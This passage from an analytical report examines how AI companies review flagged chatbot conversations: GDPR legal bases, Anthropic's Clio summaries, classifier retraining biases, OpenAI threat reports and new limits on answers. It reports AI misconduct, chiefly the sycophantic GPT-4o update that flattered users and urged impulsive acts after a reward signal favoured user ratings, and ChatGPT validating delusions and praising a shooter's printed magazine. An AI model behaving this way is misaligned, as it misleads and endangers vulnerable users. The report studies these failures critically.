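OpenAI also needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. It mostly relies on "legitimate interests", both for improving its models and for investigating abuse when no specific law requires it to. To use this basis, OpenAI must have a real interest, and the processing must be necessary for that interest and not unfairly override the user's rights. Preventing a murder passes this test more easily than adjusting a model's writing style. Users can object to either use, but OpenAI can refuse if it has compelling grounds, as it would for a credible threat.

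For alerts about teenagers, the company cites another basis, protecting someone's vital interests.

The GDPR prohibits processing sensitive data, such as data about health, sex life, religion or political opinions, unless a special exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. A conversation about suicide contains health data. Explicit consent would be enough, but a setting that is on by default is not explicit consent. The exception for vital interests applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, which might cover some teenagers but would rarely cover an adult who is able to use a chatbot. In its Europe policy, OpenAI lists a general legal basis for each purpose but does not name an exception for sensitive data.

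Suicide alerts may still be legal. An adult who sets up Trusted Contact may have given explicit consent, and national laws can create further exceptions. The legal case for letting quality reviewers read conversations is weaker, because OpenAI could test its chatbot's tone on conversations from people who had expressly agreed.

Data minimisation, another GDPR duty, means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. In Project Lily, a reviewer may need the user's memory summary to judge a personalised reply, since ChatGPT had the same information when it wrote the reply. But the user's hobbies and location are irrelevant to a question about boiling eggs, so OpenAI could leave them out. A safety reviewer may need several older chats to tell a real plan from a story, but probably not the user's entire history.

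Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 and ordered a six-month public information campaign. According to Constantin, about €9 million of the fine was for processing data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. The case concerned the training of ChatGPT, a data breach and the lack of age checks, so it is a limited guide to how a regulator would judge human review.

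### Clio: summaries instead of chats

Companies could satisfy some of these duties by having people read fewer conversations. In *Clio* (2024), Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described a system that lets staff study how people use Claude without opening individual chats.

Clio has Claude summarise each conversation in a sample and instructs it to leave out private details. It then groups summaries with similar meanings, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, because a description of a tiny group might identify someone. Analysts see the remaining groups, such as "help with job applications", arranged from broad topics to narrow ones.

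Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics. That is encouraging for research on common uses, but a wrong summary could still mislead an analyst who never sees the original conversation.

Clio can also expose systematic mistakes by classifiers. Anthropic found that its software had wrongly flagged groups of harmless conversations, including some about combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons. An analyst who sees these flags as a group can correct the classifier once. Otherwise, reviewers might open hundreds of the harmless chats individually.

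Clio is much less useful for finding a lone attacker, because the minimum group size that protects ordinary users' privacy also hides rare dangerous users. If the minimum were 1,000 users (an invented figure), the 90 people planning attacks in the earlier example could not form a group, even if they all wrote about the same thing. Clio would either put their conversations in larger groups about crime fiction or anger at work, or discard them.

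Coordinated abuse is easier to find because many accounts do similar things. Clio helped Anthropic detect a network of accounts generating spam for search engines. To act on such a discovery, authorised staff can trace a suspicious group back to individual accounts and review them. The people in that group then lose the protection that the summaries gave them, including anyone Clio grouped with the spammers by mistake.

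## Whether review findings change models and policies

When a reviewer bans a user or dismisses a flag, the decision affects one person. The next user with a similar chat benefits only if the company learns something from the case, which could happen in four ways:

- The reviewer's verdict becomes a label for training the classifier, which then flags similar chats more or less often.
- The conversation becomes training data for the chatbot, which then answers similar messages differently.
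- The company changes a rule or threshold, such as what the chatbot may explain or when staff call the police.
- The company delays or withdraws a version of the model.

In its April 2026 safety post, OpenAI said it strengthens its models, detection methods, review processes and escalation criteria "in response to observed usage", among other things. It gave no example of a case that had led to a change.

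### New labels for the classifier

Suppose a reviewer decides that Daniel, the invented user who asked about night guards, is writing a crime story. If the company adds his chat to the classifier's training data as a harmless example, the classifier may give the next crime writer a lower score. If the reviewer decides instead that he is planning an attack, and the company adds the chat as a harmful example, the classifier may flag more people who ask about guards.

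Anthropic says on a help page about training that it may use chats flagged for safety review to get better at detecting violations, "including training models for use by our Safeguards team". Turning off the training setting does not prevent this, according to a clause of Anthropic's privacy policy quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic may therefore train its detection software on a harmless chat that was flagged, even if the user has opted out.

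Outsiders can see very little of how review findings change models. The clearest example of training on past cases is OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images, which NCMEC helped train. For threats and suicide risk, companies have not disclosed whether training labels come from reviewers' decisions or from the original automated flags, or how often they retrain the software.

It is also unclear whether a successful appeal corrects the label. Many of the 42,000 bans that Anthropic overturned in early 2026 may have been unrelated to conversations. But if some did involve conversations and nobody corrected the labels, the company could restore a user's account and still train its classifier to flag people who write like that user.

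### What reviewed cases cannot teach

Reviewers mostly see chats that an earlier version of the classifier flagged. If a new version is trained only on their decisions, its training data will include few, if any, of the chats the earlier version missed. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a million chats include 200 from people planning violence. Half of the 200 state their plans openly, and the other half only hint at them. The classifier flags 1,000 chats, of which 900 are harmless and 100 contain plans:

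| | Open plans | Veiled plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the million chats | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged and reviewed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Never reviewed | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The reviewers label all 1,000 flagged chats correctly, and the company trains a new classifier on them. According to the reviewers' labels, the new classifier finds 95 of the 100 known plans, so the company would measure its sensitivity as 95%. It also wrongly flags only 100 harmless chats instead of 900.

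But the new classifier was trained on only ten veiled plans, so suppose it finds five of the 100 plans that nobody reviewed. It then catches 100 of the 200, the same number as the old one. Its real sensitivity is still 50%, and the company can't detect this with its own test because the test doesn't include the missed chats.

The classifier could even get worse. A company that needs more examples of harmless chats might take them from the unflagged ones, since nearly all of those are harmless. The 90 veiled plans would then go into the training data labeled as harmless and train the classifier not to flag chats like them.

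Random checks of unflagged chats would find few of the missed plans, because such plans are rare. Missed cases found in other ways are therefore especially valuable. For example, if the classifiers never flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account, developers could use its chats to train them to detect what they missed.

Companies can also write test conversations themselves. In an update on its mental health work, OpenAI describes new tests that simulate long conversations with users in distress. These tests don't depend on what the old classifier flagged, but they can include only dangers their designers thought of.

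### When reviewers' mistakes become labels

Reviewers can also make mistakes. In the earlier example of police referrals, 14 of every 15 people they reported were harmless. If the company trained its classifier on those decisions, most of its examples of "attack planning" would be harmless chats. The classifier would learn to flag whatever alarms reviewers, which might often be realistic fiction.

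Human review can reinforce a classifier's mistakes when reviewers' decisions are used to train the next version. If a reviewer trusts a high score and confirms a harmless chat as a threat, the next classifier learns from that label and gives similar chats even higher scores, which makes them harder for the next reviewer to dismiss. The software and the reviewers would agree more often, and a company that measured only their agreement would think both were improving.

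Training a classifier on reviewers' decisions also spreads individual reviewers' errors. When a reviewer mistakes slang in an unfamiliar dialect for a threat, the mistake affects only the chats in one queue, but a classifier that has learned from that reviewer may flag everyone who writes in the dialect.

A company could train its classifier only on cases where two reviewers independently chose the same label. That would remove many careless labels, but it would also remove the ambiguous chats that are most useful for training it, and it would keep any mistakes both reviewers made. Labels based on what police found would be better evidence, but OpenAI refers few cases to police and may never learn how they ended.

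### Flagged chats as training data for the chatbot

A reviewed chat can also show that the chatbot gave a bad answer. If ChatGPT had told Daniel when guards at a particular warehouse changed shift, OpenAI could train it to answer such questions more cautiously, whether or not Daniel was dangerous.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this training. The company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. It then has the model write several replies to a prompt, scores them with a set of "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. A reviewed chat could provide a prompt, an ideal reply or a score.

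The leaked Project Lily documents that Cox obtained describe people reading real chats to improve OpenAI's models. They are outside evidence that judgements from quality review are meant to feed into this training. No comparable documents about safety review have leaked, so the only evidence is what the companies say, and Anthropic's wording has changed.

In 2024, Anthropic said it could use flagged chats to improve its abuse detection but not its models, according to Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024). In the December 2026 version of its model training notice, Anthropic lists chats "flagged for violating our Usage Policy" among the data it may use to train its models. It says it may use the same material at more than one stage of training, including those for building safety tools and for making Claude itself helpful and safe.

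Read literally, the notice's reference to "our models" allows Anthropic to train Claude on flagged chats. The phrase could also mean only Anthropic's classifiers, which are Claude models too, so the practical change may be smaller than the wording suggests. Anthropic has not published an example of a flagged chat that changed how the public version of Claude replies.

Training a model to refuse requests like those in flagged conversations could do harm if the flags were wrong. Anthropic once found that its software had flagged harmless conversations about combat in Dungeons & Dragons. If Anthropic had used them to teach Claude what to refuse, Claude would have become worse at helping people play the game.

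Companies may more often make the opposite mistake of acting against the user without correcting the chatbot. Three months after OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account, ChatGPT reportedly praised the ammunition magazine she had 3D-printed. Whatever OpenAI had learned from the first account did not prevent that reply. A safety reviewer's main job is to decide what to do about the user, so a company needs someone else to ask what the chatbot should have written.

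### Threat reports end with bans

OpenAI gives much more detail about investigations into organised abuse. Its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company investigated some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much larger operation. The accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The institute's website contained copied academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that presented Russia favourably. OpenAI banned the accounts and judged that the campaign had probably reached few people.

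OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), an earlier collection of cases, follows a similar pattern. It covers a scam network apparently based in Cambodia, a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing, and a Russian operation that had returned after a previous disruption. The Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models.

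These reports are good evidence that investigations lead to bans, but not that the findings change how OpenAI trains ChatGPT or its classifiers, because a ban requires no change to either. The reports also help other companies look for the same networks on their own services.

A ban is probably the right response in many of these cases. Covert operators' requests often look like legitimate ones, so training ChatGPT to refuse them would mostly turn away honest users. The company also has a reason not to disclose improvements to its detection, since the operators read its reports.

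That reasoning works less well for violence and suicide. If ChatGPT tells someone how to avoid being flagged, or discourages a suicidal teenager from telling his family, the reply itself is dangerous, and other users could still get the same reply after one account is banned. OpenAI could publish what it corrected in such cases, which would be less likely to help attackers than describing its detection methods.

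### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that some of its testers had doubts about, then withdrew it within days. The episode is the best-documented example of how the company weighed people's judgement against its measurements, although the testers were testing the model before release, not reviewing flagged chats.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users and, by the company's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Several changes had looked beneficial individually, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

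An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. On the main signal alone, training favours the honest reply. It favours the flattering reply once users' ratings make up more than a third of the total. If they make up half, the flattering reply scores 0.7 and the honest one 0.6.

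OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured flattery, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times suggests that OpenAI had a clearer warning than it described. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement. But three employees told the newspaper that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Four employees said that users of the new version were also more likely to return daily, which gave the company a commercial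 reason to prefer it.

Both accounts could be true if people in the channel discussed flattery in general and nobody recorded it as a formal objection to this release. In that case, OpenAI missed the warning because its process had no way to handle a concern that a team could describe but not measure.

By Sunday, user complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem obvious. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Two days of public use led to changes that the testers had not brought about before the release.

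The withdrawal only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI returned hundreds of millions of people to its version from late March, which had improved at maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, soon wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the newspaper reported that these included the March version.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine its training and the model's instructions. In a longer account that followed, it also promised to test for sycophancy as part of its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block a launch over a model's behaviour even if the measurements looked good.

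The last promise would be the most valuable one for reviewers of flagged chats too, because their findings are often worrying impressions. There seems to be no public example of OpenAI holding back a release because of what safety reviewers read in users' conversations, though such a delay might never be disclosed.

### Looking for fraud and missing distress

Reviewers can report a pattern only if the company has set its software to flag it. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were still looking for abuses such as fraud, not for distress. Users who were losing touch with reality broke none of the rules the investigators were enforcing, so their chats were not sent for review.

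OpenAI learned of the problem in other ways. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received many strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman passed the emails on to his staff. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails had put the behaviour "on our radar". Press reports followed, and in August Adam Raine's parents sued the company.

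By November the New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had suffered a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine had gone to hospital and three had died. A newspaper hears mainly about the most dramatic cases, so the number is weak evidence of how common such crises are. But reporters without access to the chats found serious cases that OpenAI's searches had not been designed to find.

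OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested how its technology answered questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later told the newspaper that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), OpenAI researchers followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study could not rule out that unhappy people simply used ChatGPT more, but the finding was a good reason to investigate.

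In August 2025 OpenAI changed its default model to GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusions more. An October update was meant to make the model better at recognising distress. The company also began searching chats for signs of suicide and self-harm and introduced alerts to parents.

It also started to measure the problem. After GPT-5's release, a team analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, the equivalent of 560,000 people. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause those symptoms, but the estimate shows what companies can learn from a broad sample of conversations, since emails from users could never have revealed the scale.

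Outside tests support the claim that the model improved. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, praised GPT-5's advice but said it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI later tested for that weakness using simulated long conversations.

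The model and the review process both changed, but emails, journalists, researchers and a lawsuit first prompted the changes. Safety reviewers could hardly have done so, because the company had not yet asked them to look for the problem.

The improvements also met resistance inside OpenAI. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company was also about to let users choose a friendlier personality. A finding that makes a model safer can therefore lose its effect if the company later rewards the old behaviour again.

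### The October 2026 limits on answers

Changes to rules are easier to observe than changes to training because companies often announce rule changes. For example, OpenAI loosened its threshold for police referrals after the Tumbler Ridge attack, and on 30 October 2026 it announced new limits on what ChatGPT will explain.

ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, even if the information is available elsewhere online. According to Constantin, it will not reconstruct an attack, describe how the attacker obtained the weapons, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. OpenAI wrote that these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". People can still ask about warning signs and the effects on victims.

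ChatGPT will give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems, even in chats that seem harmless. If any user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, it will also be more cautious with information that could be misused, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI did not define those signs.

The announcement followed months of public pressure:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
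| June | Florida sues OpenAI after two shootings, and several states send it a subpoena |
| 2 September | Thirty more people sue over the Tumbler Ridge attack |
| 24 September | Mother Jones publishes its first article on the shooter's chats |
| 7 October | The Youth AI Safety Institute rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk" |
| 14 October | Eight state attorneys general sue OpenAI |
| 30 October | OpenAI announces the new limits |

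The alleged gunmen in both of the shootings behind Florida's suit had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). The eight states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) discussed the new limits alongside growing scrutiny of AI companies, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) discussed them alongside the Institute's rating.

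OpenAI's delay in announcing the new limits gives reason to suspect that pressure mattered, though it doesn't prove it. The company had known about both of the shooter's accounts since February. If reading her chats had been enough to prompt the limits, it could have introduced them in the spring. Instead, it announced them more than eight months after the attack and five weeks after the public learned what the chats contained.

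OpenAI's limits also match what the public had already learned. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026) reported the Mother Jones findings under a headline about advice on maximising casualties. Five weeks later, OpenAI restricted detailed comparisons of the harm that attacks had caused.

Some of the work probably began earlier. A system that adjusts ChatGPT's answers when recent chats contain warning signs is hard to design in five weeks, and OpenAI had written in April that it was improving how ChatGPT recognised such signs across conversations. Its reviewers also made more than 200 police referrals between July and September, so they had many recent cases to learn from. Most likely, OpenAI already had some of the findings, and public pressure affected when and how strictly it acted on them. Dated internal documents could show whether reviewers had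 asked for these limits before September.

Whatever prompted the limits, they will mostly affect harmless people. Suppose that half of the 200 users OpenAI referred in a quarter had asked for details of past attacks, and that one in every 1,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users asked out of curiosity or for work. That would be 100 people of concern and 900,000 harmless users, or 9,000 harmless users for each person of concern. Referring all of them to the police would be indefensible. Most people lose very little when an answer is less detailed, so OpenAI can limit answers much more widely than it refers users, but historians, journalists and people who train schools to prevent attacks will lose something useful.

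It may also be hard to tell whether the limits on ChatGPT's answers work. A would-be attacker can find the same details elsewhere, so a fall in questions about carrying out an attack might only mean that people had stopped asking ChatGPT. OpenAI could check whether users with warning signs ask fewer of these questions after a limited answer than they did after a full one.

The Community Safety Report that OpenAI announced on the same day could provide some of the missing evidence. The company has promised that the report will cover the effectiveness of its safeguards, new policy changes, and anonymised examples of violence-related harm and "what we're learning". Rijo points out that OpenAI has committed only to sharing "meaningful findings" and can decide which findings are meaningful. To show that reviews had led to a change, the report would need to describe the kind of case that prompted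 it and give the date reviewers first raised the problem.
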